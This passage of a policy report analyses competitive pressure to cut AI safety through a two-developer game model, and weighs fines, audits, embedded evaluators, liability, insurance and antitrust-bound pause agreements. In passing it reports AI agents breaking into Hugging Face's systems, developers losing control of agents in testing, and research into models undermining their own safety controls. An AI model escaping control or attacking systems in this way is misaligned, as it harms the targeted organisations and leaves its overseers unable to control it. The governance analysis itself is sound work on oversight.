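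The conflict remains even with two documents, because the company makes one decision about each model. Suppose Anthropic wrote in a published Risk Report that the industry-wide risk was high but that it would release its model because its own share of that risk was small. The AI Office could reasonably ask how the company had judged the same model's risks acceptable under the code.

Anthropic might answer that the code concerns the risk from its own model, which is small because equally capable models are already available. The code leaves some room for this argument, since companies write their own criteria for accepting risk and may use market analysis to estimate it. OpenAI could make a similar argument if it lowered its safeguards without meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

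The stricter reading is more convincing. Under the code, companies define their risk tiers mainly by what a model can do, and a model that needed a filter is no less capable after a competitor releases one without a filter. And if "acceptable" meant "little worse than the competition", the duty would weaken as the whole industry became more dangerous.

A signatory can therefore include a competitor clause in its voluntary policy without breaching the code, but it should use the clause only if the risk would still be acceptable after it lowered its safeguards. The code doesn't state this explicitly. To find out whether a company's judgement of the risk depends on its rivals, the AI Office could ask it to also state in its Model Report whether it would still consider the risk acceptable if no rival had a comparable model.

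## Which measures change the incentive to cut safety?

A developer that tells the AI Office how its rivals affect its decisions can still profit from cutting safety. To remove that incentive, a measure has to change what the developer expects to gain or lose. In the two-developer game, cutting safety raised a developer's expected winnings from 50 to 64 if its rival was careful, and from 20 to 40 if its rival was careless. A measure therefore has to outweigh a gain of 14 to keep a developer careful when its rival is careful, and a gain of 20 when its rival is careless.

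### How large must the change be?

Suppose a developer that cuts safety expects a penalty of 15. If its rival is careful, cutting safety brings 64 − 15 = 49, just less than the 50 it would get by being careful too. But if its rival is careless, cutting safety brings 40 − 15 = 25, which is still more than the 20 it would get by being careful. This penalty is therefore enough only if each developer expects the other to be careful. Once the expected penalty is above 20, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

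The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a regulator detects half of all cases, the fine must exceed 40. If it detects a tenth of them, the fine must exceed 200, twice the prize. If winning were worth €10 billion, the expected penalty would have to exceed €2 billion, so a regulator that detects half of all cases would need a fine above €4 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with annual sales of €40 billion is €1.2 billion.

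A law could instead make the winner pay for the damage if its model causes a disaster. A developer that cuts safety alone wins 80% of races, and a fifth of those wins end in disaster, so it would have to pay in 16% of races. The payment must exceed 14 ÷ 0.16 = 87.5 to deter it. If both developers cut safety, each wins half the races and causes a disaster in only 10%, so the payment must exceed 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200. The developer may be unable to pay this, since it is more than the whole prize, which the disaster has already wiped out. If its other assets are worth 60, it can't lose more than that, and cutting safety alone still brings an average of 64 − (0.16 × 60) = 54.4, compared with 50 if neither developer cuts safety.

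Under a sharing rule, the winner gives the loser a fraction *x* of the prize. Two careful developers still expect 50 each. A developer that cuts safety alone expects to keep 64(1 − *x*) from its own wins and receive 20*x* from its rival's, a total of 64 − 44*x*. This is less than 50 when *x* is above 14/44, or about 32%. A careful developer with a careless rival expects 20 + 44*x*, which is more than the 40 it would expect if it also cut safety when *x* is above 20/44, or about 45%. The rule doesn't require anyone to detect carelessness, because the payment depends only on who wins.

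An inspector could also check the winner's model and block its release if the developer had been careless. Suppose the inspector catches a fraction *d* of careless winners. A developer that cuts safety alone then expects 64(1 − *d*), which is less than the 50 it would expect from staying careful if *d* exceeds about 22%. If both cut safety, each expects 40(1 − *d*), which is less than the 20 it would expect from staying careful if *d* exceeds 50%. This assumes that nobody gets the prize when a release is blocked. If the prize went to the other developer, subject to the same inspection, the second threshold would also be about 22%.

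Better tools could also make careful work faster. If they lowered a careless developer's chance of beating a careful one from 80% to below 62.5%, a developer that cut safety while its rival did not would get less than 50, because a fifth of its wins would still end in disaster. If the chance fell below 60%, a careful developer would win more than 40% of races against a careless rival, so care would be the better choice whether or not the rival was careful.

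| Change to the game | Stops a developer from cutting safety alone | Makes care best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty for cutting safety | Above 14 | Above 20 |
| Payment by the winner after a disaster | Above 87.5 | Above 200 |
| Share of the prize that goes to the loser | Above about 32% | Above about 45% |
| Chance of blocking a careless winner | Above about 22% | Above 50% |
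| Careless developer's chance of beating a careful one | Below 62.5% | Below 60% |

These numbers come from an invented example, so they don't show how large a real fine should be. They are more useful for comparing how measures work. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called for better models of races for this purpose. A penalty can also be too broad. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing every unsafe developer can lower social welfare in some short races, because it also holds back beneficial innovation.

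### When is it enough to reveal neglect?

Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal that a developer has cut safety, but the developer loses nothing unless someone reacts. Suppose auditors expose half of all careless winners in the game. Customers and investors would have to take away more than 44% of an exposed winner's prize to deter a developer from being the only one to cut safety. Even if they took all of it, a developer with a careless rival would gain nothing by being careful.

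Customers are most likely to react to faults that affect them. Investors may react to a wider range of problems, because a lawsuit or a ban can lower the value of their shares. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises investors to ask more questions if a company has no audit record. But they have little financial reason to object to a danger the company will never have to pay for. Publicity therefore works best where a regulator or court can act on it.

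Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, "If there are no hard constraints, then it is easy to do motivated reasoning". A company that wants to keep up with competitors can persuade itself that slightly shorter tests will do.

Revealing neglect also makes fines more effective. In a version of Han and colleagues' race model, an unsafe developer can be found out at any step. If an inspector had a 10% chance of noticing neglect each month, the chance of noticing it within a year would be about 72%. A fine of 28 would then be enough to make care the best choice in the two-developer game. With a single inspection that had a 10% chance of noticing neglect, the fine would have to be 200.

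### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company has many such chances, and can learn things that testing the finished model can't show, such as whether managers shortened the testing. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes furthest, although Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. If Anthropic removes something from METR's findings, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

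Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Those examiners work for an authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. In the game, METR raises the chance of detection, but others have to impose any penalty.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR, one of Anthropic's evaluators, takes no money from AI companies. Some of the others are less independent. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together.

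OpenAI announced its own programme, with four assessors, on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a planned four-month investigation by a team of six into whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

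OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

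There is some evidence that outside review changes what a company publishes. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it expected the company to revise the public version. However, delaying a model is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than changing a report, and both embedded programmes are too new to show whether evaluators can cause a delay.

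The most serious objection is that developers choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may say. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. But METR (2026) had disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published. Evaluators also have a reason to soften their criticism if they want developers to invite them back.

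An evaluator with access to several competitors' internal models could notice that one company was testing much less than the others, without telling the others what that company was building. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The safeguards under discussion in October could make such comparisons harder, because they included barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

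### Who has to accept an audit?

If audits are voluntary, the developer that most needs one can refuse. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised independent audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal duties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't set a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

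Illinois has gone further by requiring developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for an independent audit every year from January 2028. The auditor must have no financial conflicts, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the state's law to apply (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

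The technology industry group TechNet objected that the Illinois law would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgements. The concern is fair, because there is no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework. Since a vague framework is easier to follow than a strict one, a developer could respond to the audit by promising less in its framework.

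California passed two laws on auditors in September, but neither requires developers of advanced models to hire one. Auditors must register from 2029, can't audit their own earlier work, and can't assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. California does require independent audits of child safety in companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Governor Gavin Newsom has also asked experts whether the state should require the leading developers to have evaluators on site, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports.

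A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside reviews nationwide and replace the state laws on advanced models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports compulsory reviews. This makes sense, since OpenAI already pays for some reviews and would like its rivals to do the same. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November.

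### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports show a regulator what went wrong, including failures that never reached the public. Several reports from one developer in a short time may suggest that it is rushing. The reports can also help competitors avoid the same mistake, which makes it easier for everyone to be careful. Illinois will require a report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

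Companies have to find and report their own failures, so one that monitors its models closely will find more incidents and may look worse than a competitor that hardly monitors them. When California sued OpenAI in November, its complaint relied partly on the company's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were incidents reported by the company, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Other developers could conclude that it is safer not to look for such incidents.

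A regulator can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. American aviation regulators go further and usually waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through a confidential system. For AI, such protection should probably not extend to a company that knowingly skipped its tests, or companies could escape penalties for neglect just by reporting it.

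Employees can reveal neglect before it causes an incident. They may know that a manager cut testing from four weeks to one, or that the company left a problem found in testing out of its report. California already protects employees who report serious risks, and from 2028 Illinois will also require large developers to provide anonymous internal reporting channels, according to The National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

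The experts' ratings of whistleblower protection were unusually consistent across different kinds of risk, but they reflect expectations rather than observed effects. A legal right to report a problem may not be enough to persuade employees to do it. Those who own shares could lose a lot of money by delaying a release, and colleagues may guess who made an anonymous report if only five people knew about the problem. The company must also have broken a rule. If its framework allows one week of testing, a report that testing lasted a week gives a prosecutor little to act on.

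### Licences and limits set by outsiders

A regulator that can refuse a licence can withhold the prize, so it doesn't need to collect a fine. In the game, blocking half of careless winners is as effective as an expected penalty of 20. A refusal also comes before the release, while a fine or lawsuit usually comes afterwards.

The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that check developers, rather than the developers themselves. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, says that competing verifiers would apply one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. Competition might improve verifiers' methods, but it might also help developers find the most lenient verifier. Because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier could work for years before being exposed. A public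 body could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers to developers.

Another objection to outside limits is that regulators may set them too low, which delays useful products, or too high, which gives official approval to dangerous models. Staff at the leading developers also know more about their models than most officials do. But if each company sets its own limit, as under the EU code, the company with the loosest defensible limit can release first. The evidence for licensing comes mainly from other industries, such as aviation and medicine, whose regulators have had much longer to learn what makes a good test.

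### Making the winner pay

If liability law makes developers pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to work out how much care is enough, so a regulator doesn't need to know this in advance. They also have to consider losses to people outside the company, which they would otherwise leave out of their decisions.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could help show whether legal action changes the incentive to cut safety. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major developer faces. No court has ruled on the allegations.

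The claim for profits matters more for competition than the civil penalties, which are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Having to give up the profits would take away the financial reward, much as refusing a licence withholds it. But a court would have to decide which profits came from the alleged misconduct, and the value of the months a company saved by testing less is hard to estimate.

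Liability is weakest against the worst disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer that expects to go bankrupt after a large disaster has no financial reason to prevent an even larger one. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. California's new law on auditors could weaken liability further, because it makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A good audit deserves some credit in court, but a lenient one could give a developer legal protection for little effort.

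### Insurance and an industry mutual

Compulsory insurance would help with the problem of bankruptcy, because developers would pay premiums before any disaster. Suppose each developer in the game needed cover of 250. An insurer that could recognise carelessness would charge a developer 40 (16% of 250) if it were the only one to cut safety, and 25 (10% of 250) if both did. Both premiums exceed the gain from cutting safety. A careful developer would pay nothing, since its wins never end in disaster.

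If an insurer couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones, it would charge them all the same, and a developer wouldn't lower its premium by being careful. Insurance would then give developers less reason to be careful than liability alone, because the insurer would pay for the damage. Insurers estimate most risks from past claims, but there have been few serious AI accidents and no catastrophes, so they have little data for setting premiums. An insurer might also refuse to cover the largest losses, leaving the government to pay.

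In the expert survey on AI risks, one participant suggested that developers could jointly own an insurer that enforced minimum standards. The insurer could send its own engineers to inspect members, and each member would have a reason to want the others inspected. Similarly, American nuclear power companies must all contribute if an accident at any one reactor exceeds that plant's own insurance.

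But sharing the cost without inspections would be a mistake. If the two developers in the game split the cost of every disaster equally, the damage would have to exceed 175, instead of 87.5, to stop one from cutting safety while the other stayed careful. It would have to exceed 1,000, instead of 200, to make care the best choice whatever the rival did. A careful developer would still pay half the cost of its rival's disasters, so it would save little by being careful. A mutual therefore has to charge careless members more or expel them, and expulsion is a real threat only if the law requires insurance.

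### Sharing the winnings

A sharing rule lowers the value of coming first. The winner might have to pay its competitors or give them access to its technology. Developers would have to agree to the rule before anyone knew who would win, and a company that is already far ahead has little to gain by signing.

Under a windfall clause, companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner gave away half its prize, a developer would get 25 by being careful and 32 by being the only one to cut safety, which is still 28% more. The donation changes the choice only if losing developers value the good causes, and so mind losing less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found, using an extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, that firms would join such a clause in many situations, and more often when the competition was more dangerous.

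The evidence for profit sharing is entirely theoretical, and the theory leaves out an important drawback because developers in the model can't choose how hard to work. A real company that expects 45% of its rival's profits may invest less and wait for the rival to succeed. That could slow the race, which some people would welcome, but it would also delay useful products and give investors a reason to support a company that hasn't agreed to share.

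### Public funding that makes care cheaper

Governments can also fund research that makes safety work faster. If a public laboratory cut the time a test takes from six weeks to two, a company would gain only two weeks by skipping it. This approach wouldn't require anyone to detect neglect or any company to give up its lead. The results would need to be available to every developer, or they would only help one of them win.

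Governments should choose the research carefully, because a partial safety improvement can increase the danger by making developers less careful. If 65% of careless wins in the game ended in disaster, both developers would be careful and there would be no disasters. If new research lowered the figure to 20% without making careful work any faster, both would have less to fear and would cut safety, and a fifth of races would end in disaster. Research into faster testing doesn't have this drawback, although a company could still use the time it saved to release more models.

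A government could also reward careful developers directly. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) studies such rewards alongside punishment. In the game, paying a developer 20 for being careful has the same effect on its choice as an expected penalty of 20 for being careless. But taxpayers would pay for the reward, and someone would still have to check that the developer had been careful.

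### How a measure can feed the race

Publishing what models can do lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but it also shows competitors how far behind they are. In November OpenAI released data on how well successive models predicted text, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Rivals can use the same data to judge how fast they have to move, and this can lead them to take more risks, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Developers could avoid this by giving the detailed results to a regulator in confidence.

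Publishing evidence that one developer has neglected safety can also lead others to neglect it. If the expected penalty in the game is between 14 and 20, a developer does best to match its rival's level of care, so news that the rival has cut safety would be a reason to do the same. Participants in the 2026 race experiment also tended to choose the unsafe option after their rivals had. A regulator that exposes a careless developer should therefore act against it quickly, before others conclude that they have to follow.

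The fixed costs of complying with a safety law can change which companies compete. If the required audits and staff cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, and one with sales of $500 million would spend 4%. Exempting small companies solves that problem but allows a well-funded newcomer with little revenue to train a very capable model under lighter rules. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would match the danger better than one based on sales.

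Driving out smaller firms might make the race safer, since having fewer competitors usually reduces risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But it would concentrate power, which experts rated almost as severe a risk as competition. Public funding for the basic tests would reduce the burden on small firms without exempting them from the tests.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it changes | Kind of evidence | Does a law now require it? |
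|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Raise the chance of detection | Expert ratings; a few published reviews | Illinois, annually from 2028; New York, once, according to WTOP News |
| Evaluators inside companies | Give evaluators repeated chances to detect neglect | Early pilots; no measured effect on releases | No; California is considering it |
| Incident reporting | Raises detection; helps others avoid mistakes | Expert ratings; experience in aviation | Yes, in the EU and California; New York from 2027 and Illinois from 2028 |
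| Whistleblower protection | Lets employees reveal hidden neglect | Expert ratings | Yes, in California; Illinois from 2028 |
| Licensing and outside limits | Withhold the prize from a careless developer | Game theory; other industries | No general safety licence in the EU or US; China requires registration, mainly to control content |
| Liability | Makes the winner pay for harm | Game theory; an undecided lawsuit | General laws may apply; courts have yet to settle how |
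| Insurance or an industry mutual | Charges for risk before a disaster | Game theory; nuclear power | Not under the EU AI Act or the three state laws |
| Profit-sharing | Narrows the gap between winning and losing | Game theory only | No |
| Public funding of safety research | Reduces the time lost by being careful | Game theory only | No; governments can choose to provide it |

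## Can rivals agree to slow down?

Fines, licences and liability all depend on a regulator or a court. Developers could also agree among themselves to be careful. This is the most direct way to end a race, and it would not require an official to judge how much testing is enough.

In the two-developer game, a promise alone wouldn't be enough, because either developer could still gain by breaking it. Companies usually solve such problems with a contract. If a developer that cut safety had to pay a careful rival more than 20, each developer would do better by being careful, whatever the other did. But competition (antitrust) law may make such a contract illegal, and courts don't enforce illegal contracts.

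A safety agreement between rivals has the same structure as a cartel. Two petrol stations that undercut each other earn less than if both kept their prices high, yet each would gain by undercutting the other alone. Competition law deliberately keeps them in that dilemma because drivers get cheaper petrol. When AI developers compete by testing less, the public may be worse off. But a joint slowdown would also save developers money on chips and let them earn more from their existing models, so regulators have reason to be suspicious even if the developers sincerely worry about safety.

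### What the law forbids between competitors

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to pause research and hold back models looks like a restriction of output, so a court might never consider whether it improved safety.

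Even if a court heard the argument, it might not accept safety as a justification for rivals agreeing to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

The main EU rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is separate from the AI Act's Article 101 on fines. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement is exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

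Two European cases suggest which agreements between rivals competition law might allow. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, which set a minimum standard. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, which in effect made the legal minimum a maximum. AI developers could make the same mistake as the carmakers if they agreed that 20 days of testing was enough and the most careful of them then cut its testing from 30 days to 20.

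An American waiver wouldn't protect a company in Europe. There is nobody there to ask for one, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Companies have to assess their own agreements. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but it doesn't bind the courts.

### Safer forms of cooperation

Many kinds of safety work don't require rivals to agree on what they will sell or when. Felstead thinks most of these would probably survive a legal challenge, although uncertainty may still discourage companies from trying them.

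| What rivals do together | How it helps | Where the legal risk begins |
|---|---|---|
| Test one another's models | One company may find faults that another overlooked | Access to unreleased models can reveal product plans |
| Share data on incidents | Companies can avoid repeating a failure | The data include prices, customers or release dates |
| Write standards for testing | Results become comparable, and smaller developers needn't invent their own tests | The group shuts out competitors or discourages stricter tests |

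OpenAI and Anthropic tried the first of these in 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. The companies tested only models that were already public, so neither could warn the other about problems before a release.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers some protection for joint research. Courts must judge such projects by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause.

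The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023, is the main permanent channel for this kind of cooperation. In 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds independent safety research, helps members agree on general principles, and runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing safety information. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how much members disclose. The Forum can make careful work easier, but a member that wants to release a model early can still do so.

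### The dispute of 2026

By April 2026, the US Justice Department was watching for improper cooperation in AI. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, declined to discuss that case but said his staff monitored collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

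On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan for slower AI progress (Amodei, 2026). He argued that this was needed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He used "pacing" to mean allowing enough time for safety work and outside checks, without halting training. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

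OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported him the same day. But Altman added that companies didn't need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before improving safety (The Free Press Journal's *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*).

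The two companies' positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because rivals probably don't need an antitrust waiver to discuss how to test a model but probably would need one to agree on how fast to improve it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction between sharing technical information about threats and coordinating release dates, investment or the pace of innovation.

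Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

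On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs date the alleged agreement mainly to the public exchange of 12 September. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable.

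The subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement. Rivals who publicly endorse the same idea haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and US courts don't treat similar behaviour alone as a conspiracy. The companies have also continued to release new models, which makes the alleged harm harder to prove. However, private discussions between the companies could be better evidence than their public statements.

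By October, AI companies were apparently asking for much more than a waiver for conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes them asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit on everyone's speed could help it keep its lead.

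In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One said industries had long used safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. Another argued that officials can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

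Guidance can influence a court, but, as the subscribers' suit shows, it doesn't stop customers from suing. A company that wants certainty needs a new law, and the proposal furthest along in September would protect warnings between rivals but not an agreement on pace. The proposal, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. According to Asianet Newsable, lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill.

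By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on the suit, and no agency appeared to have granted a waiver. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to meet regularly on industry standards. But the voluntary accord is unlikely to protect them if they discuss release dates at those meetings. The president also does not seem to want a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

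### A pause that starts only when rivals join

A developer that is willing to slow down only if its rivals do can make its promise conditional on theirs. For example, it might sign an agreement to pause for three months that takes effect only once three named rivals have signed too. Signing carries little risk, because the developer doesn't have to pause until those rivals are also bound. A signed agreement also wouldn't leave a developer to judge for itself whether its rivals were being careful, as Anthropic's current policy does.

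Choosing which developers to name is difficult. If the agreement names every serious competitor, any one of them can block it. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but still can't take effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, haven't. If an agreement between developers names only the leaders, a developer just behind them can use the pause to catch up.

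Once the pause begins, someone must verify that every signatory has stopped the kinds of training the agreement covers, including training of models the signatory never plans to sell. A developer that secretly keeps training gains the whole length of the pause on its rivals. If it started two months behind, a three-month pause would put it one month ahead.

The other signatories could respond to cheating by ending the pause. In the two-developer game, if a careful developer also cuts safety when it discovers in time that its rival has cheated, the rival gets 40 instead of 64. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile if the chance of discovery exceeds about 58%. This threat works without a fine, but carrying it out would leave both developers careless, which is worse for everyone else.

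### Pausing when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a different trigger in 2023. Under their scheme, which Felstead analyses, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training and using that model. Other developers are told and pause work on similar models. They all investigate, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which carry different legal risks:

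| Version | How it works | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers promise one another to pause | Considerable, because it restricts output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor, which tells them all when to pause | Uncertain; objective tests and an independent auditor would help |
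| Legal requirement | The law requires the pause | None |

A developer has less to lose by admitting that its model failed a test if all developers then pause. A developer two months ahead would lose its lead if it paused alone for three months, but would keep it if everyone paused. However, developers whose models passed would lose three months because of someone else's failure, which would give them a reason to press for easier tests.

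An inspector would have to verify that developers ran the tests properly, reported the results, and then stopped. A developer can cheat by hiding its own failure to avoid the delay and the cost of new safeguards, or by secretly continuing after a rival's failure to gain on everyone who paused. Evaluators inside the companies could help detect both kinds of cheating.

Felstead suggests amending the 1993 research law to allow such pauses if they are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to a specific danger. A pause required by law avoids the antitrust problem altogether and also binds developers that would never have signed an agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include pacing and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

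### Promising to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In principle, this could end a race at its most dangerous point, when two developers are close to the goal and each fears that the other will win.

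To apply the clause, someone would have to verify how close the rival was and whether it was careful enough to deserve help. The rival might have to reveal its most valuable secrets to a competitor that could then decide not to stop. Because OpenAI judges whether the conditions are met, it could keep competing without clearly breaking its word, and lose only some trust. Felstead concludes that the lack of set criteria ("no goalposts exist") is a bigger problem than the risk that OpenAI might change its criteria.

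Helping a rival also creates a legal risk that stopping alone would not. A company can leave a race on its own, but it needs the rival's consent to help, and the two would then have an agreement that removes a competitor. The clause would be more credible if the companies agreed in advance on who would judge whether its conditions had been met and what share of the rewards the helper would receive. These terms would make it similar to the profit-sharing rule.

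### Agreements between countries

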